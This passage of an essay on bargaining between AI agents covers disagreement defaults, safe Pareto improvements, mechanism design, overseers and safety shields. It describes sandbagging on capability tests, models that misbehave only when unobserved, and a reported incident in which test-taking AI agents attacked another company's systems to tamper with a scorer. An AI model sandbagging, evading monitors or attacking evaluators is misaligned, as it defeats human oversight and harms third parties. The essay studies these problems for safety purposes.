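When *d* is below 4, this is a version of the game of Chicken. It has two equilibria in which one agent is tough and the other gives way, and each agent prefers the one in which the other gives way. It also has an equilibrium in which both choose at random, which requires the two demands to have the same expected payoff. If the partner is tough with probability *r*, the expected payoff is 6(1 − *r*) + *dr* for a tough demand and 4 for a modest one, so *r* = 2/(6 − *d*).

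| Worth of the default | Chance that an agent is tough | Chance of the default | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 20% | 4% | 4 |
| 0 | 33% | 11% | 4 |
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 4 |

A milder default reduces the agents' loss from each failure, but they fail more often, and in this equilibrium the two effects cancel out exactly. The agents therefore gain nothing, and an owner who loses money on every failed night is worse off. None of this happens if the agents have a settled custom about who gives way, so the table shows a risk of milder defaults rather than a forecast.

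A bargaining model by Rasmusen has a similar mechanism. Whoever has the larger share would lose more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which leads to an even split. This restraint should be weaker when a breakdown would do less harm.

### Treating a harmless clash as a war

Ideally, a failed negotiation would do little damage, but the agents would bargain as if it would do a lot. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows how the parties behind the agents could arrange this. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how a game is played that leaves every party at least as well off as the original game would have, whatever its outcome.

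In their example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each country leaves the decision to a representative, who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Aliceland's payoff is listed first.

| | Bobbesia: armed, demands | Armed, refrains | Unarmed, demands | Unarmed, refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: armed, demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
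| **Armed, refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Unarmed, demands** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Unarmed, refrains** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, so both representatives will do it. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war and each loses 3.

The two parliaments can instead tell their representatives to choose only between the unarmed options, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each side, although it is really worth 1. The representatives then face a game with exactly the same payoffs as the armed game. If they would have gone to war, they now make incompatible demands without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The payoffs for all other outcomes are unchanged.

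The parliaments don't need to know how likely war was. If they expected the armed game's symmetric equilibrium, in which each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, they would expect war one time in sixteen. The new instructions would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

Each parliament's instruction must be public and binding, and must apply only if the other parliament gives the matching one. If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could send its army and get 5 while Aliceland got −5.

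The argument also depends on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing that option does not change how they play. Second, they play *isomorphic* games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if relabelling the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other. In the journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer add that they assume the representatives have no conflicting incentives of their own.

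That last assumption is a strong one to make about AI agents. If an agent knows the clash is harmless and cares about what really happens to its country, the default is mild for it, so it may demand more. The arrangement works only if the agent actually acts on the −3.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to produce this kind of behaviour in language models. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that draws threats away from what the agent's principal cares about. For example, an agent might care as much about preventing other agents from burning their own money as about preventing them from spending it to hurt its principal. An extortioner can then threaten to burn money instead, and if it carries out the threat, the principal is unharmed. Oesterheld and colleagues compared four ways of getting an agent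 to react equally to both threats. Fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that organises a model's work) did better than simple prompting, and scaffolding did best. A firm that wants its agent to treat a harmless default as bad probably shouldn't rely on an instruction in the prompt.

In some games, one party can make the change alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. Robot 2 manages the resource and guards it closely because robot 1 always does better by stealing. The guarding slows both robots down. Robot 1's owner can rule out stealing and adjust the robot's goals so that it chooses between projects as it would have before. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource, and both owners benefit.

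### Agreeing on an improvement

There may be several safe Pareto improvements that favour different parties. On the cluster, the firms could replace the idle night with a 5–5 split or a 7–3 split. Either split is better for both firms than the idle night, but firm 1 prefers 7–3. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. It could bring back the disagreement that the improvement was supposed to make harmless.

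DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial solution. In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. The paper assumes that each player has beliefs, possibly wrong, about the other's program and maximises their average payoff given those beliefs. In one example, two AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting slots. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first player and 1 to the second, and slot 2 reverses these payoffs. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the players don't meet and both get 0.

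Each player may expect the other's program to give way to one that always insists. If both players act on this expectation, they both submit programs that always insist, and there is no meeting.

A *renegotiation program* first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original programs. If the result is wasteful and the other program also renegotiates, each proposes a replacement that is at least as good for both sides. If the proposals match, both programs carry out the replacement. Otherwise, each acts as its original program would. In the example, both might propose slot 3 whenever they would have chosen different slots, so each gets 1 instead of 0.

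A player might fear that being willing to renegotiate will invite tougher demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players will still prefer to renegotiate if they are certain that other programs won't punish it. This means that if another program doesn't end up renegotiating with a player's program, it treats that program the same way it would have treated the player's original program.

Under similar assumptions, players don't have to agree on one particular improvement, because they are also willing to accept a minimum payoff. Each player is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get in any *efficient* outcome, which is 1 in the meeting example. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. Accepting this minimum is safe because a tough opponent then gets no more than if it had given in completely.

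The guarantee is weak when one side could win everything. If the owner approves any division of the cluster, the worst efficient outcome for each firm is to get nothing, which is no better than an idle night. If the owner approves only divisions that leave each firm at least 3 units, the guarantee rises to 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that their bound can't be improved in general, because players with conflicting interests may fail to get beyond the minimum.

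### Promises that others can check afterwards

These schemes require a lot of transparency, since each party must be able to verify what the other's agent values or read its program. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies promises that others can check just by watching what happens.

The simplest approach is a promise not to take certain actions. In the paper's example, Alice is a contract lawyer who can hide loopholes in a contract, so Bob insists on a simple contract that suits neither of them. If Alice credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob can accept a more flexible contract. They still have to bargain over the terms, but both do better whatever demands they make.

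In another example, two countries dispute part of a sea passage that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. They agree to settle the matter with a *token game*, in which each writes "announce" or "navy" on paper and both reveal their choices at the same time. They have promised in advance what they will do after each combination of choices.

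| Choices | Payoffs without the token game | Average payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

If both write "navy", for instance, they toss a coin in public. If it lands heads, they share the disputed part and get 2 each, and if it lands tails, they fight and get −10 each. The other improvements come from plans that the countries would never follow without a promise. In these plans, both claim the whole passage but only one, chosen by lottery, sends its navy. That country gets 8 and the other gets −1.

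The token game changes every payoff *v* to 0.6*v* + 2, so it is isomorphic to the original and avoids the problem with milder defaults. In the original game, a country does better by sending its navy if it thinks the chance of meeting the other navy is below 23%. If a treaty changed only the payoff for war, from −10 to −4, that threshold would rise to 43%, and a country would take the risk more often. In the token game the threshold stays at 23%, because the payoff for giving way also improves.

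The countries also don't need to change their representatives' goals. But somebody has to enforce the result of the coin toss, whether through courts, reputation or, on a cluster, the owner's software.

Few games have improvements of this kind. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) therefore lets players also promise to destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or trade with outsiders. In randomly generated games, payments between players made improvements much more frequent and larger. Trading with outsiders works in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary. The players sell an outsider a financial contract whose value depends on the result of the token game. The outsider then has money at stake and, like the outsider in a group penalty, may try to influence the result.

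### Comparing rules without predicting play

The same reasoning can help a deployer choose between rules. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a principal who picks the game that others will play. They compare three versions of Chicken. The first has an extra action that is always worse than another, and the second removes it. The third doubles every payoff in the second and then adds 4. If the players ignore the extra action and play isomorphic games the same way, they will reach corresponding outcomes in all three. The third game is then better for both players than the first, so the principal can choose between them without predicting who will give way.

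The principal can also rank results by its own preferences instead of the players', so a deployer could use the method to look for rules that are better for itself. Checking whether one game is a safe improvement on another is computationally hard in general, but Oesterheld and Conitzer found an efficient way to do it under assumptions like these two.

Many pairs of rules still can't be ranked this way. For example, if the owner only makes the default milder, the new game isn't a rescaled copy of the old one, so the two assumptions aren't enough to determine whether the agents will clash more often.

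### Doubts about adoption

Agents might not adopt a safe Pareto improvement even when one is available. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni's 2026 plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, sets out these doubts. The center studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. DiGiovanni expects such systems to use these improvements by default, but considers this "not overwhelmingly likely".

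One concern is moral hazard. An improvement leaves the agents' original demands unchanged, but an agent that expects a clash to be harmless may start with a higher demand. Others may then refuse to take part. They might insist that the agent demand no more than it would have if they had refused. A stricter condition is that it demand no more than it would have if it had known in advance that they would refuse. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the others take part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had expected no improvement, meets only the first condition. DiGiovanni leaves open which condition agents need to meet.

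Early decisions might also make an improvement impossible later. Two AI systems could each bind a successor to demand 60% of the same resource, before either learns what the other has done. Or developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had cut it off from all humans. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for this case. Developers may hesitate to add one, since it would let a system change its own goals when nobody can supervise it.

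Oesterheld has pointed out a further gap in the theory. An improvement is better for everyone than the original way of playing, but some other instruction might be even better for one party. For example, Aliceland's parliament might accept that the unarmed game is better than the armed one but still look for a third option that favours Aliceland.

### How often language models fail to agree

Today's agents rarely use any of these schemes, so it matters in practice how often they end up with the default. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had pairs of agents divide two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other agent had the reverse preference. The study used two small Llama models, much weaker than the best current ones.

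The agents rarely failed to agree. In free conversation, the smaller model reached agreement in 29 of 30 trials, although the scoring program missed two of these and counted only 27. The larger model reached agreement in 93.3% of trials. When the agents had to use a fixed message format, both models reached agreement in every trial.

The agreements were wasteful, though a deployer who counted only impasses would have seen almost nothing wrong. Giving each agent all of the good it prefers yields a total of 400, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. In free conversation, pairs that reached agreement averaged about 75% of the maximum with the smaller model and 76% with the larger.

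A task with three agents went much worse. The agents had six rounds to agree on exactly who would do each of five jobs, and they succeeded in one of 24 trials. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the task was too hard for the small model and the required format too strict, so the result is weak evidence about bargaining.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) found even fewer impasses between 18 models running simulated shops and their honest suppliers. Only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations ended without a deal, although this count excludes the 10.9% of negotiations that the models started but never returned to.

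A high rate of agreement can also mean that agents accept deals they should refuse. The default can't serve as a disagreement point for an agent that doesn't compare offers with it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) reports negotiations among several parties, with some agents instructed to bargain hard. GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached agreement 99.5% of the time, but in 67.8% of those agreements an agent accepted less than its fallback was worth. With reasoning, the model still agreed 95.5% of the time, and the share of such deals fell to 14.7%. Grok-4.1-Fast with reasoning agreed only 41.5% of the time but never accepted less than its fallback.

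Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, found the opposite problem. Three agents, all running on Qwen3-Next-80B, represented three groups. One agent requested a plan, another chose which plan to put to a vote, and each group received its fallback if anyone voted no. In one game, the plans paid as follows:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
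|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The requesting agent vetoed the offer, and everyone received the fallback. The proposer could have had 57 instead of 41 by offering the other compromise.

Each of the 60 games had two plans that would benefit everyone, and the requesting agent always asked for one of them. The proposer saw all the payoffs and a reminder that it needed three votes, but only 6 games ended in such a plan. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, about what would be expected from choosing plans at random. The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the requesting agent vetoed all 83 that would have harmed its group. The default protected the voters, but the proposer did not account for their using it.

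In an earlier experiment by Ali, GPT-4.1 played games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Under majority voting, 15 of 24 offers passed, each at one group's expense. When all three groups had to agree, only two offers passed, and both helped everyone. Giving every agent a veto prevented the harmful deals but left most of the possible gains unused.

A stronger model can understand all the payoffs and still give way to a threat. In a case from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), GPT-6 Astra divided camping supplies with another group and was scored on the two groups' combined points. The other group's leader offered a division worth 40 and insisted on keeping one bundle of firewood, the item that group valued least. Astra pointed out that moving the firewood would raise the total to 42. The leader then threatened to walk away, which would have left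 each group with 5 points, and Astra accepted the 40. Accepting was reasonable because the default was worth only 10 in total, but it let the other side keep the firewood by threatening an outcome that would have hurt both groups.

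## Choosing a default without knowing what the agents want

GPT-6 Astra could weigh the threat to walk away because it had figures for what each group would get if the talks failed. Deployers often don't have such figures. Cooperation is an equilibrium only if each agent's payoff from it is at least as high as its payoff from the default, and the deployer may have to guess both payoffs.

Sometimes no default works unless the owner knows what the agents want. Suppose the firm that would gladly lose a night if its rival lost one too values each unit its rival loses at 1.25 units. Each firm loses 2 units in an idle night, so the spiteful firm loses 2 and gains 2.5 from its rival's loss. A default deters such a firm only if the firm loses more than 1.25 times what its rival loses. If the owner knows that firm 2 is the spiteful one, it can respond to unapproved requests by giving firm 1 a quarter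 of the machines and firm 2 nothing, so that firm 1 loses one unit and firm 2 loses two. If the owner doesn't know which firm is spiteful, it needs a default under which each firm loses more than 1.25 times what the other loses, which is impossible.

The owner could try to find out what the agents want, or it could look for a rule that works without that knowledge.

### Agents that hide what they can do

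*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, by the economists Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris, studies how a designer can find out what an agent wants and what it can do. The agent first describes itself, the designer then sets permissions and rewards, and finally the agent acts. The description can be any behaviour before deployment, such as how the agent performs on a test. A high score proves ability because an agent can't pass a test that is beyond it, but a low score proves little because the agent may have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

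If a designer can achieve an outcome with some procedure of this kind, it can also achieve that outcome with one in which agents describe themselves honestly and then follow the recommendations they receive. The rewards must also deter combined deviations, in which an agent pretends to be weak, receives the lenient terms meant for weak agents and then does something a weak agent couldn't.

Most of the paper's examples use one simple task. The right action is a number *θ*, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. On the cluster, *θ* could be the share of machines a job needs. The human wants the action *θ*, but the agent wants *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the one it wanted.

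Suppose an agent of ability *c* can't take an action above *c*, and the designer can cap the action further. If the designer knew the agent's bias *b*, it would set the cap at 1 − *b*, which is tighter for more biased agents. Let bias rise with ability, with *b* = 0.4*c* − 0.1. An agent of ability 1 should then have a cap of 0.70, and an agent of ability 0.8 a cap of 0.78. The abler agent does better by posing as the weaker one, and the designer can prevent this only by giving both the same cap, so testing their ability doesn't help. If all abilities from 0.5 to 1 are equally likely, the best common cap is about 0.75. If bias instead falls with ability, abler agents should have looser caps and will show their ability to get them, while weaker agents would like the same caps but can't pass the test. The designer then does as well as if it had known each agent's ability and bias.

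Leading AI companies' safety policies require stricter safeguards once a model's tested abilities pass a threshold. A model that expects a halt after a high score has a reason to score low. Even without such reasoning, if developers retrain or withdraw the models they catch misbehaving, the remaining models may be those that misbehave only when unobserved.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the model to interactions that continue over time. It separates what an agent can do from what the deployer authorises it to do, and treats future permissions as an incentive. For example, the cluster's owner could let agents that cooperate this week book larger jobs next week. But this only works if the agents value future access, and the owner may also not know whether they do.

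### An overseer that can refuse

A deployer that can't read an agent's preferences might use an overseer to read them. Bergemann and colleagues consider a weaker AI overseer that can't do the agent's job but can see its bias, for example by monitoring its reasoning. The overseer either lets the agent act freely or imposes a default action of 1/2. On the cluster, this default would give every job half the machines, regardless of how many it needed.

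The human's average loss under the default is 1/12, or about 0.083, because the right action can be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent with bias *b* that acts freely always misses the right action by *b*, which gives the human a loss of *b*². The human would therefore approve agents with a bias of up to about 0.29 in either direction.

If the overseer has a bias *w* of its own, approval costs it (*b* − *w*)² and the default costs it 1/12 + *w*². It approves if

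(*b* − *w*)² ≤ 1/12 + *w*².

With *w* = 0.1, the overseer approves agents with a bias of up to about 0.41. At a bias of 0.4, the human loses 0.16, nearly twice as much as under the default. The overseer is too lenient because the agent's wishes are closer to its own than to the human's, and because it dislikes the default more than the human does. It is also too strict with some agents that have negative biases, refusing those between −0.29 and −0.21. With *w* = 0.3, the overseer approves biases of up to 0.72, at which the human can lose six times as much as under the default.

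The human could give the overseer finer tools, such as the power to set a range of permitted actions or to attach rewards to actions. Rewards let the overseer steer the agent to exactly the action the overseer wants. Giving the overseer more power never hurts the overseer, but it can hurt the human. The table shows the human's loss, in thousandths, when the overseer's bias is 0.1 and each agent's bias is either 0 or 0.3. The loss under the default is 83.

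| The overseer can | Agent's bias is 0 | Agent's bias is 0.3 | Average if 5% of agents are biased | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or impose the default | 0 | 90 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Set a permitted range | 2.7 | 63.3 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 14.8 |
| Set rewards | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In this example, the overseer wants every action to be 0.1 higher than the human does. If it can only approve or refuse, it does not interfere with an unbiased agent. If it can set a range, it forbids actions below 0.2. If it can set rewards, it raises every action by 0.1. Setting ranges or rewards does more good than harm when the agent is badly biased. The simple default is best for the human if fewer than about 9% of agents are biased, and rewards are best if more than about 12% are.

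The human can also limit which rewards the overseer may choose. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu of reward schedules that produces exactly the right action even if the human knows only an upper limit on the overseer's bias. Each schedule cancels one particular bias in the agent, but leads the agent to take an extreme action if the overseer has misstated that bias. If the overseer's bias is at most 0.1, the extremes could be 1.6 and −0.6, which the overseer dislikes so much that it reports the agent's bias correctly.

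This menu is the opposite of a safe default, because it relies on the threat of an outcome that the human would hate too. An overseer that misread the agent's bias by 0.1 would send the agent to an extreme action about one time in ten. The approve-or-default rule gives worse results in theory, but imposing the default by mistake can't lead to anything worse than the default itself.

### Scoring agents against each other

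Without a separate overseer, the designer can use what the agents know about each other. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, circumstances are high or low with equal probability. If they are high, both agents are type H. If they are low, one agent chosen at random is type L and the other is type H. The human wants both agents to take action 1 when circumstances are high and action 0 when they are low, but each agent always prefers to take action 1.

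An agent of type H assigns probability 2/3 to its partner also being H. An agent of type L knows that its partner is H. The designer asks both agents for their types and scores each report by how well the reported type's beliefs predict the partner's report.

| Agent reports | Partner reports H | Partner reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If its partner is honest, an H agent expects 5/9 from reporting H and 1/3 from reporting L. An L agent expects 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Honesty is therefore better by 2/9 for both types. The designer then cancels the agents' preference for action 1 with an opposite reward, and gives both agents a reward of minus infinity if either takes an action other than the one set by their reports.

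If each type of agent has different beliefs about the others, this method can turn any behaviour the agents are capable of into an equilibrium. But the designer has to know what each type believes, and the method needs an unbounded penalty. With a finite number of types and actions, a large enough finite penalty would do, but its size depends on the strongest preference any agent might have, and a cancelled night may not be enough. It is also an especially harsh group penalty, since it hits both agents when either one deviates.

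Honesty isn't the only equilibrium either. Agent 1 could always report H and agent 2 always L, whatever their types. Neither would gain by changing its report, and both would always take action 0, which is wrong half the time. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out other equilibria, including collusion, to future work. They present the result as a benchmark and cite experiments by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) in which training on peer scores recovered most of the accuracy that language models had lost through deceptive fine-tuning.

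The designer doesn't need reports if it knows how the agents' biases are related. Suppose one agent's bias is always the opposite of the other's, say 0.3 and −0.3. Without intervention, the human's total loss is 0.18. The designer can tie each agent's reward to the difference between their actions, so that a small disagreement reveals both biases and the rewards cancel them. With the rewards set to produce a disagreement of 0.06, the loss falls to 0.0018. But if the designer is wrong about this relationship, the rewards correct for biases that the agents don't have.

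### Rules that don't depend on the agents

All these schemes rely on knowing something other than the agents' preferences. Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, tries to rely on less such knowledge. A mean field game models a large population in which each agent responds to what the others do as a group. Graber looks for features of the environment that, for a wide range of agents, keep a bad outcome from being an equilibrium.

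In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents taking a test at OpenAI attacked another company's systems. They already had a way to produce correct answers without solving their tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had found the answers and reject any that came from a shortcut. Most of the agents that joined at the height of the attack were looking for information about the scorer or access to it. Rejecting an answer is a default outcome, and expecting it gave agents a reason to attack.

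In the model, *π* is an agent's confidence that the scorer checks. An attacker can alter the record of how it got its answer, either alone, at rate *ψ*, or with the group's help, at a rate *m* that grows with the size of the group. It also expects that someone may shut it down, at rate *η*, and that it will then score nothing. Attacking can pay only if

*π*(*ψ* + *m*) > (1 − *π*)*η*.

Therefore, no agent attacks unless its confidence is above *η*/(*η* + *ψ* + *m*), using the value of *m* when the group is largest. This threshold is 50% if altering the record is as likely as a shutdown, and 80% if it is only a quarter as likely.

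Two results hold for any values of the other numbers. First, if agents are certain that nobody checks, none of them attacks, because they have nothing to hide, but an evaluator that announced this would have given up on checking. Second, if nobody can alter the record, no agent attacks as long as attacking carries some risk and the agent has any doubt that the scorer checks. Graber recommends acting on the second result. For the cluster's owner, this means keeping the log of requests where neither agent can change it.

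Graber admits that this second result is nearly true by definition, since agents in the model attack only to change the record. The theorem covers agents that differ in skill, caution and concern for the group, but only if they all want to pass the test and have no other reason to attack. The basic model reproduces how many agents attacked in the incident and when most of them joined, but not which ones attacked or the long period beforehand when only about a fifth of those present were taking part.

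The agents had read the test's published description correctly, but OpenAI's own version of the scorer didn't check how they had found their answers, so the attack gained them nothing. Agents act on what they believe the default is, even when no such default exists.

### Firms choose agents to suit the rules

The agents' preferences may also change once the deployer announces a rule, because firms can respond by deploying different agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of agents as a game itself. In their example, two firms' agents bargain over a contract. Each firm chooses between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one. Firm 2 can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, which makes the bargaining more efficient but gives firm 2 a larger share. Firm 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

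| | Firm 1: strong | Firm 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 2: strong** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Firm 2: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Firm 2: strong with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Firm 2: cheap with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Firm 1 always does better with the cheap model, and firm 2 always does better with the cheap model and the tool. Each ends with 3.90, for a total of 7.80. Both would do better with strong models and no tool, but neither would stick to that arrangement.

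If the platform bans the tool, both firms still choose cheap models, but firm 1's payoff rises by 0.72 to 4.62 and firm 2's falls by 0.05 to 3.85. The total rises to 8.47. Firm 2 therefore has a small reason to oppose the ban or get round it, but firm 1 could easily compensate firm 2 for its loss.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also used data on bargaining between 13 language models, most of them now outdated. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models raised the total payoff by about 11%, but only if the platform also excluded Gemini 1.5 Flash. With that model available, there was a second equilibrium that was worse than no restriction. Under a more flexible scheme, the platform recommended a pair of models and gave vouchers if both sides followed the recommendation. This raised the total by about 30%, and the vouchers cost about 10% of the original total.

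Testing a default on the agents that firms use today is not enough, because firms may replace those agents once the default is set. On the cluster, a firm might switch to an agent that doesn't mind idle nights, since such an agent can hold out for a larger share of the machines.

### Defaults that everyone wants to undo

Even a well-chosen default won't deter agents who expect to escape it. The team would rather share its output than forfeit it, and both firms would welcome another arrangement once the owner has cancelled a night. In *Implementation and Renegotiation*, Maskin and Moore (1999) studied what agents will do if they can't commit to accepting a bad outcome. They assumed that agents can predict the new agreement, that no other agreement would be better for all of them, and that nobody ends up worse off than under the original outcome. An agent deciding whether to defect then compares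 what it gets from cooperating with what it will get after renegotiating.

The cluster is worth at most 4 units a night to the two firms together, and cooperation gives them 2 each. If the owner lets them settle a cancelled night between themselves, they will again have 4 units to divide. An unequal split gives one firm more than 2, so that firm would rather have the night cancelled than cooperate. With an equal split, neither firm loses anything by defecting.

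The owner could charge for restoring the bookings. If the fee were 1 unit, the firms would have 3 left to share and could expect 1.5 each, so they would do better to cooperate. But the owner would profit from every failure, as the outsider does under a group penalty. Maskin and Moore suggest using a gamble to keep the penalty effective, as Rasmusen did for teams. The agents draw lots among outcomes that cannot be changed to benefit them all, so they have nothing to renegotiate after the draw.

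Maskin and Moore disagree about how serious the problem is. Maskin has argued that fully rational parties should be able to commit not to renegotiate, and Moore has disputed this.

Automatic execution is one way to make such a commitment. Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, point out that courts dislike penalties written into contracts and that the parties can renegotiate them. They argue that smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement on a shared ledger, can impose the penalties without a court. The cluster's owner may not need a ledger, since the cluster's scheduler could cancel the bookings and lock the machines until morning, with no way for staff to override it. *Smart contracts and transaction costs* is more sceptical of smart contracts as a cure for opportunism, partly because parties who use pseudonyms can avoid damage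 to their reputations.

Automatic execution also blocks changes that everyone should want. Holden and Malani explain that a change to a contract may be a sensible response to new circumstances or a way for one party to exploit an investment that the other has already made. Courts have trouble telling which, because the relevant facts are hard to verify.

### Cases the rule doesn't cover

Writing a better rule in advance won't always avoid this loss. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, study rules that can't distinguish all the circumstances that matter. For example, an owner that can't tell when firm 2 has little to run must either leave machines idle on those nights or let firm 1 take everything on busy nights too, however severe the default.

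Huang and colleagues prove that every mechanism leaves some welfare loss in such settings. They make the strong assumption that, under any mechanism, there are circumstances in which no best outcome is an equilibrium. A loss follows almost immediately, so the argument depends on how often this holds. They note that the assumption fails if the contract can cover every circumstance, or if unlimited payments can depend on reaching the right outcome.

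Huang and colleagues' remedy is to build agents that care about others. A *prosocial* agent adds *λ* times everyone's total payoff to its own. In the prisoner's dilemma with no default, cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 2 + 4*λ* and defecting is worth 3 + 3*λ*, so cooperation is at least as good once *λ* reaches 1. In simulations of shared resources, prosocial language-model agents earned more in total and overused the resource less than selfish ones, under every type of contract and with every model tested. But selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones, so Huang and colleagues want ways to certify that an agent is cooperative. A deployer with such a certificate would already know much of what it needs to choose a default.

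Graber calls this the best argument against relying on the structure of the game, but replies that ruling out a bad equilibrium was never meant to guarantee efficiency. A deployer can give the same defence of a default that prevents damage but sometimes wastes a night.

A deployer that finds the waste too high can allow appeals, but this weakens deterrence. In the earlier example, the owner catches half of all defections, wrongly cancels one approved night in ten and uses a default worth 0, so an agent with a cooperating partner averages 1.8 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If a reviewer can restore the original bookings on appeal, and reverses 80% of the false alarms but also 30% of the justified cancellations, cooperating yields 1.96 and defecting 1.95. Cooperation yields more than before but is only barely an equilibrium. If defectors win 40% of their appeals, defecting yields 2.1,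 and the default no longer sustains cooperation.

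## How defaults are enforced in running systems

When a night's work is cancelled, a reviewer has time to hear an appeal because the machines stay idle until morning. When two robots are about to collide, software called a shield has to check their intended actions and impose the default before either of them moves. Researchers first built shields for single agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent normally has to try a bad action to find out that it is bad, and doing so could destroy a robot.

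*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extends shielding to several agents that learn at the same time. In its running example, two robots share a corridor of six squares, with the blue robot in square 3 and the orange one in square 4. Each can move left, move right or stay. If blue stays and orange moves left, they collide, though either action could be harmless if the other robot acted differently. The shield checks both choices before they take effect and, in this case, makes both robots stay. The robots then get their ordinary rewards for what actually happened, and orange gets an additional penalty of 1 because the shield changed its action.

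Unlike the idle night, the default here depends on the actions the agents choose. The shield searches for a safe combination that changes as few agents' actions as possible, so blue keeps its chosen action and receives no penalty. This principle doesn't always determine which robot is penalized. If blue moves right while orange moves left, the shield can prevent the collision by turning either robot round, and the one it turns receives the penalty. The code's method of choosing between them is a consequence rule, even if the designer didn't choose that method deliberately.

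A shield that checks only one step ahead may act too late to prevent a collision. The designer therefore writes the safety rule in a formal language and supplies a simplified model of the environment. A program then works out every state from which the shield can keep the system safe indefinitely, whatever happens next. The shield blocks any combination of actions that would take the system out of those states, even if the collision would come several steps later.

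ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tried to prevent collisions without a shield by raising the penalty for them. On four small maps with two robots each, this did not work reliably. With a basic learning method, the robots on two of the maps learned to avoid the penalty by giving up on reaching their targets. A better method still left occasional collisions on every map. With the shield, there were no collisions, and the robots earned higher rewards on three of the four maps than without it.

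### One shield or many

A central shield has to account for every combination of the agents' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build one for more than two robots on these maps, so they also designed *factored* shields, which divide the map into blocks and give each block its own shield. A robot can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it. Otherwise, it gets the default action and stays where it is. The shield for its current block must keep other robots out of its square until it leaves.

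Factored shields could handle four agents. During 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided 207 times in one environment and 14,419 times in another, while shielded agents never collided. However, the unshielded agents earned more reward in the environment with more collisions.

The safety proof covers both designs. It shows that no combination of actions that breaks the written rule ever reaches the environment, during or after training, whichever learning method the agents use. The proof assumes that the model includes every way a violation could happen, and it doesn't show that the agents will reach their targets or settle on sensible behaviour. On the cluster, a shield that adds up the requests could guarantee that they never exceed the number of machines, but not that the firm with urgent jobs gets enough machines.

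Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) object in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that factored shields save little work unless the agents rarely meet. Earlier methods either lacked a full guarantee or required the agents to communicate while running. Brorholt et al. instead give each agent its own shield, which works without communication.

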